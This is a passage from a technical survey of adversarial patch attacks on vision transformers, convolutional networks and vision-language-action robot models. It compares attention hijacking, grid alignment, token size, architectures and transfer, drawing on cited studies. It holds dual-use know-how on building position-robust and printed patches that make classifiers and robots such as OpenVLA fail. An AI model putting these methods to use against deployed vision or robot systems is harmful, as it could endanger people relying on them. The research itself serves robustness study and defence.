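*Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) includes the missing control, a random patch, though it gives no percentages. Its attack, EDPA, disrupts the image's internal representation. In the robot model OpenVLA, EDPA shifted the instruction words' attention to the patch in both the first and last layers, while a random patch left attention largely unchanged. Neither EDPA nor DRIFT rewards attention directly, so an ordinary loss can shift attention weights considerably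 even if its gradients through them are small.

Some patches may attract attention by resembling something the model already attends to. *VLA-Hijack* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that patches optimised only to cause wrong movements often came to look like parts of a robot arm. In the paper's example maps, such a patch shared the attention with the real arm. The paper's own attack suppresses the real arm's features and gives the patch arm-like features, and the patch then took most of the attention. In the artificial layer, by contrast, the key succeeds because of its position relative to the queries and doesn't need to resemble any object.

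Researchers disagree about whether explicitly rewarding attention makes an attack on a robot stronger. In *VLAGuard*, Yin and Zhang (2026) optimised patches to increase the attention weights from the tokens that produce the robot's actions. On OpenVLA, this loss alone caused many more failures than a combination of two losses that disrupt the image's features and its match with the instruction. They conclude that attention hijacking is the main cause of the failures. However, EDPA, which has similar aims to that combination, made OpenVLA fail every task in the same study, so the combination may have been unusually weak.

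*When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found almost no benefit from rewarding attention to the patch. Its attack combines several losses, one of which rewards any increase in the share of attention from important instruction words to the patch. The patch was made on one version of OpenVLA and tested on others. The robots completed 61.5% of tasks under the full attack and 62.5% without the attention loss, a difference well within the margin of error for 400 trials. Without the losses that change the image's features, they completed 85.75%. Both studies applied the reward after the softmax, where Lovisotto and colleagues would expect it to work poorly. Rewarding the logits instead in either attack would test whether that explains Lu and colleagues' result.

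## Alignment with the token grid, and token size

Nearly all the attacks on vision transformers described so far use an aligned patch, which replaces exactly one token. An attacker can place a patch that precisely when editing an image file, but not when sticking a printed patch on an object, because the camera's position determines where the token grid falls on the patch.

### What a misaligned patch covers

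If the tokens and the patch are all P × P pixels, and the patch lies a pixels to the right of a grid line and b pixels below one, it covers (P − a)(P − b), a(P − b), (P − a)b and ab pixels of four neighbouring tokens. With 16-pixel tokens, a shift of (8, 8) makes the patch cover 64 pixels, or a quarter, of each of the four. A shift of (1, 0) leaves 240 of the patch's 256 pixels in the original token and puts 16 in the token to its right.

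A 16-pixel patch has 209 × 209 possible positions in a 224-pixel image, and only 196 of them, about 1 in 223, align with the token grid. Averaged over all offsets, the patch covers 56% of the token it overlaps most.

A larger patch can contain a whole token wherever it lands. If its left edge is r pixels past a grid line, the next token begins P − r pixels later and takes up another P pixels, so the patch must be at least 2P − r pixels wide. The worst case is r = 1, which gives a minimum side of

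s = 2P − 1

or 31 pixels for 16-pixel tokens. Such a patch covers 1.9% of the image, almost four times the area of one token.

A patch that contains a whole token helps the attacker only if the right pixels fall inside that token. A 31-pixel patch contains 256 different 16-pixel squares, and the patch's offset from the token grid determines which of them becomes the token. If the attacker doesn't know the offset, all 256 squares have to work rather than just one.

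The model is this sensitive to the offset because its first step multiplies each pixel by weights that depend on the pixel's place within the token. Moving the patch by one pixel pairs almost every pixel with different weights. Rojas-Gomez, Lim and colleagues (2023), in *Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant*, proved that the same tokens reappear only after a shift by a whole token width. According to *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* (2023), cutting the image into tokens and adding position vectors break shift equivariance, the property that shifting the input shifts the output to match, whereas global self-attention preserves it. A patch moved by exactly one token therefore enters the attention layers as the same vector, apart from the position vector.

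### Moving a finished patch

Gu and colleagues made aligned patches, moved them without changing their pixels, and measured the fooling rate again. The first row below gives the rates from their main experiment for comparison:

| Shift in pixels | ResNet50 | DeiT-small | ResNet18 | DeiT-tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.6% | 61.5% | 39.4% | 63.3% |
| (0, 1) | 0.06% | 0.27% | 0.22% | 2.54% |
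| (1, 1) | 0.08% | 0.21% | 0.15% | 2.11% |
| (0, 16) | 0.31% | 8.43% | 0.46% | 29.15% |
| (16, 16) | 0.35% | 4.97% | 0.49% | 21.23% |
| (0, 32) | 0.48% | 4.26% | 0.56% | 18.19% |

A one-pixel shift ruins the patch for all four models, as Karmon and colleagues had found for a convolutional network. Shifting the patch by one whole token preserves part of its effect on the DeiTs but almost none on the ResNets. Gu and colleagues describe these token-shifted patches as "highly effective". That is reasonable for DeiT-tiny, where the patch keeps nearly half its fooling rate, but on DeiT-small the rate falls to about a seventh of its original value.

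A one-pixel shift weakened the attack on DeiT-small more than using the patch on a different image did. Patches made for one image fooled the model on 2.1% of other images, compared with 0.27% after the one-pixel shift.

ResNet50 also has a kind of grid, since its layers together reduce the image by a factor of 32. Shifting a patch by 32 pixels should therefore restore its position relative to every layer's sampling, but the fooling rate still stays below 0.5%. The grid alone therefore doesn't explain why realigned patches still fool a transformer. A likely reason for the difference is that convolutions mix the patch with the pixels around it from the start, and these differ at the new position. A transformer computes the patch's token separately from its neighbours, so the surrounding pixels don't affect it before the first attention layer.

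A patch also tends to do less damage the farther it is moved from its original position. Fu and colleagues used Patch-Fool to make a patch for the central token, then reused it at each of the other tokens in the same image. Averaged over 128 images, the patch did the most damage at neighbouring tokens and little at distant ones, on DeiT-S and DeiT-B alike. Gu and colleagues' rates also fall as the shift grows from 16 to 32 pixels. Position vectors may contribute to this, because Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that the learned vectors of nearby tokens are similar. Moving the patch also changes which part of the image it covers.

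Even a much larger patch loses most of its effect on DeiT-small when it is shifted out of line with the token grid. Gu and colleagues repeated the test with patches 112 pixels wide, which cover 49 tokens. After a sideways shift of 4 pixels, such a patch still covers 42 whole tokens, but it fooled DeiT-small on only 5.25% of images, about the same as the 6.25% for ResNet50. After a shift of 16 pixels, the rates were 34.5% for DeiT-small and 5.75% for ResNet50. The attacker controlled at least 42 whole tokens in both cases, but only the 16-pixel shift kept the patch's pixels in their intended positions within each token.

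### Making a patch for an unaligned place

In a separate test, Gu and colleagues placed the patch at a random position and then optimised its pixels there. DeiT-small's fooling rate fell from 61.5% to 47.9%, a much smaller drop than moving a finished patch caused. They report that DeiT-small remained more vulnerable than ResNet.

Moving a finished patch tests how precisely an attacker has to place it, while optimising a patch at its final position tests whether the attacker needs to control a whole token. The results show that a reused patch must be placed very precisely, but that an attacker who knows the position in advance doesn't need to control a whole token. Someone editing an image file can always choose the position in advance, so misalignment offers little protection against digital attacks.

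Gu and colleagues suggest that attention is harder to mislead when the attacker controls only part of a token. The class-token attack of Lovisotto and colleagues, repeated with patches that fill less and less of one corner token, supports this. These are the robust accuracies:

| Side of the patch | Share of the token | ViT-B | DeiT-T | DeiT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | 100% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 13.1% |
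| 14 pixels | 77% | 1.9% | 2.3% | 24.2% |
| 12 pixels | 56% | 6.3% | 17.6% | 39.2% |
| 10 pixels | 39% | 22.3% | 38.0% | 52.8% |
| 8 pixels | 25% | 50.1% | 51.2% | 65.3% |

The attack weakens gradually once the patch no longer fills the token. If a misaligned 16-pixel patch covers as much of its main token as one of these smaller patches does, it should work better, because it also controls pixels in the neighbouring tokens.

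Altering several areas smaller than a token can be enough to break either architecture. When Joshi and colleagues attacked five 8-pixel squares, each a quarter of a token in area, DeiT kept 8.3% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 12.0%. With five 4-pixel squares, DeiT kept 68.8% and ResNet-50 only 40.5%. The transformer's disadvantage against this ResNet therefore appears between a sixteenth and a quarter of a token. ResNet-101d also did better than DeiT with the 8-pixel squares, but it did only slightly worse with the 4-pixel ones.

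*On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (Croce and Hein, 2022) makes the most direct comparison of aligned and unaligned patches. It centres the unaligned 16-pixel patches on the points where four tokens meet, the (8, 8) shift described above, which gives 169 possible positions compared with 196 aligned ones. The attack uses a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size to maximise the margin by which a wrong class beats the right one. It runs 20 steps at every position, then 480 more at each of the 20% of positions with the highest loss.

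On 1,000 images, DeiT-S kept 0.0% accuracy with either placement, although aligned patches reached a much higher loss. Alignment made little difference for ResNet-50, as expected, and the more effective placement for each image left it with 1.2% accuracy. XCiT-S, a transformer that also contains convolutional layers, kept 6.7% with aligned patches and 4.9% with unaligned ones. Croce and Hein recommend spreading a patch over several tokens when attacking a transformer, but the evidence for this is weak, since unaligned patches caused only 18 more errors on XCiT-S and no more on DeiT-S.

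These results also weaken the case for a large gap between the architectures. If the attacker can try every position and optimise thoroughly at the best ones, DeiT-S and ResNet-50 both fail on almost every image. Gu and colleagues found a gap for a patch at a given position, where a ResNet often withstands the attack.

The strength of the optimiser may also explain part of the alignment effect. Croce and Hein's attack reduced DeiT-B to 0% with an aligned patch fixed in the top left corner, where Lovisotto and colleagues' attack had left 13.1%. An ordinary attack may therefore fail at an unaligned position because it searches poorly, even if a successful patch exists there. Running Croce and Hein's attack at single, randomly chosen unaligned positions would show how much of the drop from 61.5% to 47.9% remains.

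### Patches that work at any position

A printed patch has to work at offsets that the attacker can't predict. Mingzhen Shao (2023), in *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers*, addressed this by varying the position during training. The method, G-Patch, has three parts:

- A generator with five convolutional layers turns random noise into a patch.
- A placement step pastes the patch onto a training image at a random whole-pixel position.
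- The transformer under attack classifies the result, and its weights stay fixed throughout.

Training adjusts the generator to raise the average log-probability of a chosen class y:

average over images x and positions t of log p(y | x with the patch at t)

Because t varies freely, a patch that works at only one offset scores poorly. Shao trained for 40 epochs and kept the best patch, a single one for all images. These are the shares of correctly classified images that each model then assigned to the chosen class, with the range of whole 16-pixel tokens that each patch contains:

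| Side of the patch | Share of the image | Whole tokens | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 pixels | 4.6% | 4 to 9 | 6.7% | 2.7% | 59.5% |
| 64 pixels | 8.2% | 9 to 16 | 69.6% | 64.3% | 96.8% |
| 80 pixels | 12.8% | 16 to 25 | 97.1% | 88.7% | 99.6% |

The token counts don't apply to Swin-B, which starts with 4-pixel tokens and uses windowed attention.

An attack on a transformer can therefore succeed without alignment, but the successful unaligned patches were far larger. The 48-pixel patch always contains at least four whole tokens and still nearly always fails on the two ViTs. Shao's patches also had to work on all images and produce one particular class, unlike the aligned patches in Gu and colleagues' main experiment, so the lack of alignment alone doesn't explain the extra area.

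The patches had to cover about as much of the image as Brown and colleagues' universal patches did on convolutional networks, so the results are not evidence that transformers are unusually easy to fool with this kind of patch. The comparison is rough because the target classes and training methods differed and Shao tested no convolutional network.

Shao presents the generator as an alternative to optimising the pixels directly. But G-Patch may work because of the varied positions used in training, since Brown and colleagues' patches worked at random positions without a generator. Shao doesn't report the obvious control, a directly optimised patch trained on the same random positions.

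For the physical test, Shao printed patches on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone, indoors and outdoors, using ViT-B/16 as the classifier. The published examples, which include a tilted camera and a bent sheet, show that a printed patch can fool a transformer, but the paper gives no success rate for them. The digital tests are more informative about printing errors. Adding a constant to some colour channels changed the success rate on ViT-B/16 by less than 1 point, from 91.6% to 90.7% in the worse case. With its brightness range halved, the patch kept more than 80% of its original success rate.

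*IAP* (2025) reports an average success rate of 70% for printed patches, but doesn't separate transformers from convolutional networks. It trained each patch by placing it at random among four positions that different models had favoured, then photographed it from several viewpoints, five times per object. *Vision Transformers*, the 2025 study of realistic patches, lists printed tests and the effects of patch area and placement as future work.

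The fixed grid may give transformers some accidental protection. Rojas-Gomez and colleagues replaced it with a grid that adapts to the image. Their method tries each possible offset, scores the resulting tokens and keeps the highest-scoring set, so the tokens stay the same when the whole scene shifts. This makes predictions more consistent, but it could also keep an adversarial patch aligned with the grid as the camera moves. Rojas-Gomez and colleagues didn't test their models against adversarial patches.

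### What token size changes

Vision transformers also come with 8-, 14- and 32-pixel tokens. For a 224-pixel image, the geometry is:

| Side of a token | Tokens in the image | Share of the image per token | Smallest patch sure to contain a whole token | Whole tokens in a 16-pixel patch | Whole tokens in a 32-pixel patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 pixels | 784 | 0.13% | 15 pixels | 1 to 4 | 9 to 16 |
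| 14 pixels | 256 | 0.39% | 27 pixels | 0 or 1 | 1 to 4 |
| 16 pixels | 196 | 0.51% | 31 pixels | 0 or 1 | 1 to 4 |
| 32 pixels | 49 | 2.04% | 63 pixels | 0 | 0 or 1 |

For a patch 16 pixels wide, alignment matters less when tokens are smaller. The patch always covers at least one whole 8-pixel token, but never more than a quarter of a 32-pixel token.

If the patch is the size of one token, it covers more of the image in a model with larger tokens. A one-token patch covers four times as much area with 32-pixel tokens as with 16-pixel tokens, so comparing the two models by the number of attacked tokens would be misleading.

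A fairer comparison keeps the patch's area fixed, and then token size makes almost no difference to how far the patch's logits must rise. Suppose the patch covers m of n tokens and all m have the same lead Δ over the rest. Together they receive half the attention weight when

Δ = ln((n − m)/m)

In a 224×224 image, an aligned 32-pixel patch covers sixteen 8-pixel tokens, four 16-pixel tokens or one 32-pixel token. For the patch to receive half of the attention, the logits of its tokens must exceed those of the other tokens by 3.87, 3.88 and 3.89 respectively. These figures count the class token among the other tokens and assume equal logits within each group.

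Token size affects how freely the attacker can shape each token. An 8×8-pixel token has 192 pixel values, while each token vector in a base-size model has 768 entries, so the linear map can produce only a limited set of vectors. A 32×32-pixel token has 3,072 pixel values. For a patch of a given size, larger tokens give the attacker more control over each vector but fewer vectors to control. These counts alone don't determine which helps the attacker more.

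No published study appears to vary token size alone and measure the effect on patch attacks. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* found that smaller tokens made ViTs more robust to adversarial spatial transformations, which move the image instead of replacing part of it, but made them rely more on texture.

*Seeing Isn't Believing* attacked ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32, which have 16- and 32-pixel tokens, but its results show no consistent effect of token size. With a 32-pixel patch in the centre, the attack produced the chosen class on 96.7% of images for ViT-B/16 and 98.0% for ViT-B/32. At positions chosen with Grad-CAM, the rates were 98.4% for ViT-B/16 and 33.4% for ViT-B/32. The paper also gives identical results for ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/16 with randomly placed 32-pixel patches, which suggests a copying error.

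A better test would be to train the same ViT with 8-, 16- and 32-pixel tokens and attack all three versions with 32-pixel patches. Positions at multiples of 32 pixels are aligned with all three token grids, so the patch's area, position and alignment could stay the same.

### Input resolution

Raising the input resolution while keeping 16-pixel tokens also makes each token cover less of the image. A 384-pixel image has 576 tokens, each covering 0.17% of it. Whether this makes a model safer depends on whether the area the attacker can change grows with the image. Lovisotto and colleagues used a 16-pixel patch at both resolutions and found the 384-pixel models more robust. Joshi and colleagues let the attacker change three tokens at 384 pixels and one at 224, about 0.5% of the image in both cases. The 384-pixel ViT kept 1.3% accuracy, compared with 13.6% for the 224-pixel version.

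Part of that reversal may come from letting the attacker change three separate places, since the 224-pixel ViT fell to 0.9% when the attacker could change two tokens. For a printed patch, share of the image is the more realistic budget. A sticker covers the same fraction of a photograph after resizing, so it covers about three times as many tokens at 384 pixels as at 224.

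## Windowed attention, convolutional layers and attention-free designs

DeiT splits the image into tokens once, then lets every token attend to every other token in all 12 layers. Several later designs restrict this attention, put convolutions before it or replace it altogether. Comparing them under the same attack helps to show which part of DeiT makes it vulnerable, although they differ from DeiT in more than one way.

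### The route a patch takes in each design

Swin Transformer first divides a 224-pixel image into a 56 by 56 grid of tokens, each 4 pixels wide. Each token attends only to the 49 tokens in its window, which is 28 pixels wide. The next layer shifts the windows by three tokens so that information can cross the old boundaries. Between Swin's four stages, a merging layer combines each 2 by 2 group of tokens into one, leaving 28, 14 and then 7 tokens on a side.

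In the first layer, a patch that lies inside one window can affect only 1/64 of the tokens. The shifted windows of the second layer raise this to at most 1/16. The effect can reach the whole image during the third stage. In the fourth, a single window holds all 49 remaining tokens, so attention is global. By then, several layers have mixed the patch with its surroundings.

Windows don't make it harder for a patch to dominate the softmax, though. A 16-pixel patch inside one window can fill 16 of its 49 tokens. Those tokens need a logit lead of only ln(33/16), or about 0.7, to receive half of the attention in that window, whereas a single token in DeiT needs a lead of 5.3. Even in the third stage, where the patch is about the size of one token, the required lead is 3.9. If windows protect Swin, they probably do so by limiting how far the patch's influence spreads.

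LeViT keeps global attention but produces its tokens with a convolutional stem of four 3 by 3 convolutions, each of which halves the resolution. Each of the 196 tokens depends on a region of 31 by 31 pixels, and neighbouring regions overlap. Away from the image border, a patch of 16 by 16 pixels therefore affects at least four tokens but covers at most 27% of the pixels that any one token depends on.

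MLP-Mixer uses the same 16-pixel tokens as DeiT and has no attention. For each channel, it takes the column x of 196 numbers, one per token, and computes

x + W₂ g(W₁ x̂)

where x̂ comes from the normalised tokens, g is a smooth activation function, and training fixes the tables W₁ and W₂. A patch can reach every position in the first layer, as in DeiT, but it can't change the weights. Because g isn't linear, the patch can still affect how the other tokens' contributions combine.

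ConvNeXt is a convolutional network built by changing a ResNet step by step to resemble Swin. Its first layer cuts the image into non-overlapping 4-by-4-pixel squares, and its later filters are 7 by 7. Each of these later filters reaches three positions from its center in every direction, which is 12 pixels in the first stage and 96 in the last.

| Design | How positions exchange information | Mixing weights depend on the image | What an aligned 16-pixel patch replaces |
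|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT | Attention over all tokens | Yes | 1 of 196 tokens |
| Swin | Attention within windows | Yes | 16 of 3,136 tokens |
| LeViT | Convolutions, then attention over all tokens | In the attention layers | No whole token |
| MLP-Mixer | A small network across all positions | No | 1 of 196 tokens |
| ConvNeXt | 7 by 7 convolutions | No | 16 of 3,136 squares |

### Is attention the cause?

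Gu and colleagues trained Swin, LeViT and MLP-Mixer models and attacked them with a single patch, as they had done with DeiT and ResNet. Swin was about as robust as the convolutional networks, and LeViT was between those networks and the plain transformers. The attack fooled Mixer-base on 31.36% of images, close to ResNet50's 30.6% and about half of DeiT-small's 61.5%. Gu and colleagues concluded that self-attention causes the transformers' weakness, because Mixer divides the image in the same way as DeiT but has no attention.

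This conclusion rests on very few models. Mixer-base has more than twice as many parameters as DeiT-small, and size alone can matter a great deal, as the gap between DeiT-B and DeiT-S under Patch-Fool shows. The last step also differs, since DeiT classifies the image from its class token while Swin, LeViT, Mixer and the ResNets average over positions. An attacker who captures the class token's attention controls everything the classifier receives, whereas averaging gives each position a fixed share of the classifier's input. Testing a DeiT that averages its tokens would separate this effect from that of attention between image tokens.

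Swin also complicates the conclusion, because it uses attention but did about as well as the convolutional networks. Gu and colleagues suggest that one patch can't manipulate Swin's attention because each token attends only to a local region and the shifted windows keep changing which tokens interact. They also found that smoothing the softmax made DeiT and LeViT more robust but hardly helped Swin, which suggests that concentrated attention accounts for less of the damage a patch does to Swin. It is therefore more defensible to attribute the vulnerability to global attention between tokens than to attention in general.

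### Attacks that ignore Swin's windows

Gu and colleagues' attack may also understate Swin's weakness, because they designed it around DeiT's token grid. Of the grid's 196 positions, 64 put the patch inside one of Swin's first-layer windows, 96 put it across two and 36 put it across four. The attacker therefore controls a larger part of one window at some positions and smaller parts of several at others, and averaging over all positions hides any that are especially vulnerable.

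Du and colleagues measured Swin-T's accuracy under Patch-Fool at each of the 196 patch positions, using 500 images. Accuracy varied irregularly, with sharp changes between positions. Window boundaries could cause some of this variation, but so could sampling error, since with 500 images each accuracy has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. An attack that chose its position based on the window layout, or rewarded high logits within windows, would be a better test of Swin.

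Swin is also vulnerable to some patches. Mingzhen Shao's 48-pixel universal patch, which has to work at any offset, succeeded far more often on Swin-B than on ViT-B/16. Swin's smaller tokens may make it easier to find a patch that works at every offset, because a patch can have only 16 different offsets from Swin's 4-pixel token grid, compared with 256 from ViT-B/16's 16-pixel grid.

Swin resisted patch attacks better than ConvNeXt in the undated follow-up by Joshi, Akula and colleagues and in the 2026 study of vehicle-roof patches by Shrestha and colleagues. But the first attack on Swin-T in the 2026 study failed, which shows how easily a weak attack can make this design look safe.

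Kumar and Agarwal found that ready-made patches from older convolutional networks reduced Swin-Tiny's accuracy only from 85.74% to 83.71%, but this is weak evidence of how the model would perform against an attacker with access to it.

### The opposite ranking under whole-image attacks

Limiting how far a patch's influence spreads gives no obvious protection against an attacker who slightly changes every pixel, since every window already contains the change. Fu and colleagues tested this with 20-step PGD at a strength of 0.001. Swin-T kept 38.80% accuracy and LeViT-256 kept 36.42%, compared with 53.70% for DeiT-S and 35.00% for ResNet-50. They conclude that local attention and convolutions help a model capture local features, which improves its accuracy on clean images but makes it more vulnerable to small changes.

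The gap is smaller between the larger models, Swin-B (47.16%) and DeiT-B (52.20%). For LeViT, the gap also depends on the attack. LeViT-256 was level with DeiT-S under one version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error, but 20 points behind under AutoAttack.

Du and colleagues ran both kinds of attack on the same models. They used five PGD steps with a limit of 1/255, which an ordinary image file can store, and Patch-Fool on randomly chosen tokens. VMamba and Vim are state-space models, a newer design without attention. These are the robust accuracies:

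| Model | Whole-image PGD | Patch-Fool, 1 token | Patch-Fool, 4 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 16.4% | 6.6% | 0.0% |
| Swin-T | 7.3% | 40.3% | 2.2% |
| DeiT-B | 21.6% | 25.4% | 0.0% |
| Swin-B | 21.6% | 43.7% | 2.2% |
| VMamba-T | 28.3% | 50.7% | 11.5% |
| VMamba-B | 33.8% | 59.7% | 10.2% |
| Vim-small | 36.1% | 63.5% | 21.0% |

Swin-T is 34 points ahead of DeiT-S when one token is attacked but 9 points behind when the whole image is attacked. A design that helps against patches can therefore weaken a model against small changes across the whole image. This trade-off isn't inevitable, since Swin-B leads DeiT-B against patches and ties with it against the whole-image attack.

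The patch results also agree with Gu and colleagues' ranking. When Fu and colleagues attacked a random token, ResNet-50 kept 31.57% accuracy, slightly less than Swin-T. Attacking four tokens still makes Swin fail almost completely.

### State-space models

A state-space model reads the tokens in sequence and carries a summary, the state, from one to the next. For token x at step t, the state h and output y are

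h(t) = Ā h(t−1) + B̄ x(t), y(t) = C h(t)

Ā determines how much of the old state is kept, B̄ how the new token is added to it, and C how the layer computes its output from it. Vim scans the sequence forwards and backwards, while VMamba scans the image horizontally and vertically. A patch can therefore affect distant tokens, but only through a state that every token in between also changes.

Both models compute B, C and a step size Δ from the tokens, and Δ also changes Ā, so a patch can alter the weights that mix tokens, which are fixed in Mixer. In principle, a patch could produce a large Δ that erases much of the earlier state and writes the patch's own content strongly. This would be a rough counterpart to attention hijacking, but Du and colleagues didn't test for it.

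VMamba and Vim did better than transformers of similar size in both tests by Du and colleagues, but some of that advantage may come from a weak attack. When they blocked the gradient through Δ, PGD became stronger against every VMamba model except the smallest, and VMamba-B's accuracy fell from 33.8% to 23.2%. They interpret this as a sign that Δ protects the model. It also means the ordinary gradient is a poor guide for the attack, so the 33.8% figure was too high. They didn't repeat Patch-Fool with the gradient blocked, so its results may have the same problem.

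Vim-small's clean accuracy was 84.7% on the 2,500 images in the patch test but 80.5% on the full test set, a larger difference than random sampling would normally produce.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (2024) found a narrower advantage under whole-image attacks. The tiny and small versions of VMamba did better than the matching Swin models, but the base version didn't. PGD reduced nearly every model's accuracy to almost zero.

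The position of the patch matters for VMamba much as it does for a ResNet. Du and colleagues found VMamba-T most vulnerable near the centre of the image, and they link this to the order in which it scans tokens. VMamba was more robust than Swin to adversarial tokens, but Swin kept far more accuracy when they set whole tokens to zero. Tests with blank squares therefore cannot replace adversarial attacks for evaluating these designs either.

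### Convolution and attention, with and without adversarial training

In 2022, Croce and Hein compared DeiT-S, ResNet-50 and XCiT-S, three models of similar size. XCiT computes attention between feature channels instead of between tokens, and uses convolutions to pass information between neighbouring tokens. A token under a patch therefore can't take attention weight away from other tokens.

With standard training, XCiT-S was the most robust, followed by ResNet-50 and then DeiT-S. This order fits the idea that global attention between tokens is the weak point, but even XCiT-S kept only 4.1% accuracy when the attack could use either aligned or unaligned patches. The large differences that Gu and colleagues found between DeiT, Swin and Mixer might also shrink under an attack this strong.

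The order changes after adversarial training, in which a model learns from images that an attack has altered. These models trained against whole-image changes of up to 4/255 and had never seen an adversarial patch:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Whole-image attack | Patch attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 66.4% | 35.6% | 21.4% |
| ResNet-50, from Bai and colleagues | 68.2% | 36.7% | 14.5% |
| XCiT-S | 72.8% | 41.7% | 18.7% |
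| ResNet-50, retrained | 68.9% | 36.7% | 16.3% |
| ResNet-50, modified | 69.9% | 44.0% | 17.1% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 70.7% | 46.2% | 21.9% |

DeiT-S is now almost 7 points ahead of Bai and colleagues' ResNet-50, although the two are about level under the whole-image attack. Both models came from the same study, which set out to train them alike. Aligned patches also lost their advantage over unaligned ones on DeiT-S. In the adversarially trained models, the most damaging patch positions were on features of the object, regardless of architecture.

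Transformers aren't always more robust than convolutional networks after adversarial training. Fu and colleagues applied a faster version of this training to DeiT-Ti and ResNet-18, then attacked both with Patch-Fool. With one token attacked, DeiT-Ti kept 22.48% accuracy and ResNet-18 kept 23.48%. With two, DeiT-Ti fell to 6.25% and ResNet-18 to 11.58%.

Croce and Hein trained the last three models in the table themselves, which makes it easier to see what the architecture contributes. The modified ResNet-50 has ConvNeXt's non-overlapping input layer and wider layers of filters that each process one channel. These changes added 7.3 points over the retrained ResNet-50 under the whole-image attack but only 0.8 under the patch attack, well within the margin of error for 1,000 images. ConvNeXt-T's further changes added 4.8 points under the patch attack, but Croce and Hein tested them individually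 only with whole-image attacks, so it isn't clear which ones helped.

The best input layer is also uncertain. In Croce and Hein's step-by-step test, replacing ResNet-50's original input layer with a non-overlapping one raised accuracy from 16.7% to 35.4% under an attack that limits the total (L2) size of the change. But Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) found in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* that a stem of several small, overlapping convolutions was better still, raising ConvNeXt-T's accuracy from 28.9% to 40.2% under the same kind of attack. *Robust Principles* (2023) ranked the input layers in the same order for convolutional networks.

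Of the attacks Singh and colleagues tested, the L1 attack is the closest to a patch attack, which they didn't test. It limits the sum of all pixel changes to 75, enough to turn 25 pixels from black to white, and can concentrate the changes in one place. With basic training, a convolutional stem raised ViT-S's accuracy under this attack from 15.1% to 20.4%. The stem may therefore account for part of LeViT's advantage over DeiT. Attacking two standard DeiT models that differ only in their stems with patches would test this directly.

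### Register tokens

Some newer vision transformers, including versions of Meta's DINOv2, add register tokens, which are learned tokens that correspond to no part of the image. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) introduced them because large transformers tend to turn a few background tokens into outliers with very large norms. The class token attends heavily to these outliers. Registers take over the outliers' role, so the image tokens no longer contain outliers.

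A model that already sends most of its attention to a few unusual tokens, or outliers, might be easier to hijack with a patch. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) found that fewer than ten neurons in one layer of a CLIP model seemed to drive the outliers. Copying these neurons' highest activations to a chosen token moved an outlier there, and the class token's attention moved with it.

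Outlier tokens lose most of the information about their own part of the image, so Jiang and colleagues used them to hide misleading text. Their test images had the name of a wrong class written over an object, which made CLIP choose that class 50.5% of the time. Moving outliers onto the text reduced this to 7.5%, about the same as painting over the text. A token can therefore receive a lot of attention without passing on what its pixels show, so a large attention weight alone doesn't prove that a patch controls the output.

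The method first has to find the text, and nobody had optimised the text against the model, so the result may not carry over to adversarial patches. *ObjectCompose* (2024) comes somewhat closer to an attack because it changed image backgrounds adversarially. DINOv2 models with registers averaged 73.00% accuracy on these images, compared with 68.93% for those without. But a background covers far more of the image than a patch, and there seems to be no published comparison of models with and without registers under an optimised patch.

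## Whether patches transfer between convolutional networks and transformers

Nearly all the attacks described so far need access to the model they target. An attacker who doesn't know which model a system uses has to make the patch on a substitute, called a surrogate. If such patches don't transfer between convolutional networks and transformers, keeping the architecture secret or running one network of each kind offers some protection.

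### What two models have to share

An attack moves the patch's pixels along the gradient of the surrogate's loss. Let g_B be the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the same pixels, and θ the angle between the two gradients. A small step of length η then changes the target's loss by about

η ‖g_B‖ cos θ

so the patch transfers only if the two gradients point in similar directions for much of the attack. A one-token patch has 768 pixel values, and two unrelated directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04, positive or negative. Such a step has about 4% of the effect of the best step for the target, and it is as likely to lower the target's loss as to raise it.

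A patch optimized for one image and one position can exploit anything that works on the surrogate model. On DeiT, this includes the weights that turn 256 pixels into a token vector and the queries and keys that determine how much attention the token gets. ResNet has no counterpart to either, and other transformers have different values for both.

Gu and colleagues tried their single-image patches on other models and found almost no transfer. They don't state which model in each pair they attacked, so the table below uses the reading that best fits their other results. The last column gives the fooling rate of a model's own patch after a one-pixel shift:

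| Model under attack | Patches made for the three other models | Its own patch, one pixel out of place |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.04% to 0.09% | 0.06% |
| DeiT-small | 0.13% to 0.30% | 0.27% |
| ResNet18 | 0.06% to 0.16% | 0.22% |
| DeiT-tiny | 1.79% to 2.20% | 2.54% |

A patch made for another model was about as effective as a misplaced one. Transfer also failed between the two DeiTs and between the two ResNets, so these patches are specific to a single model rather than to a family. DeiT-tiny's rates were higher probably because any unusual square causes errors in it slightly more often.

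### Patches that work on many images

Training a patch over many images and positions tends to cancel out details that exploit one photograph, because each step has to help on average. Gu and colleagues could recognise nothing in targeted patches made for a single image and position, but patches trained over many images and positions showed parts of an object from the chosen class, on both ResNet and DeiT. Any classifier trained on ImageNet has learned to recognise that object, so these patches are more likely to transfer.

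*Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack* (2023) offers a cruder test of the same idea. Its attack, DevoPatch, cuts a rectangle from a real photograph of another class, pastes it at the same position in the attacked image, and searches for the smallest rectangle that still changes the model's prediction. The study compared these patches with gradient-based ones of the same sizes and positions. When the goal was one particular class, the gradient-based patches never transferred between ResNet-152 and ViT-B, while the photographic patches transferred on 10.4% of images from ResNet to ViT and 18.2% from ViT to ResNet. However, the photographic patches covered about a quarter of the image, so either label was arguably correct.

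A patch that works on many images can still fail on another model. In *Sparse-RS* (2020), a paper on black-box attacks, universal patches covering about 5% of the image worked very well on new images with the same model, but not when transferred between VGG and ResNet, which are both convolutional networks.

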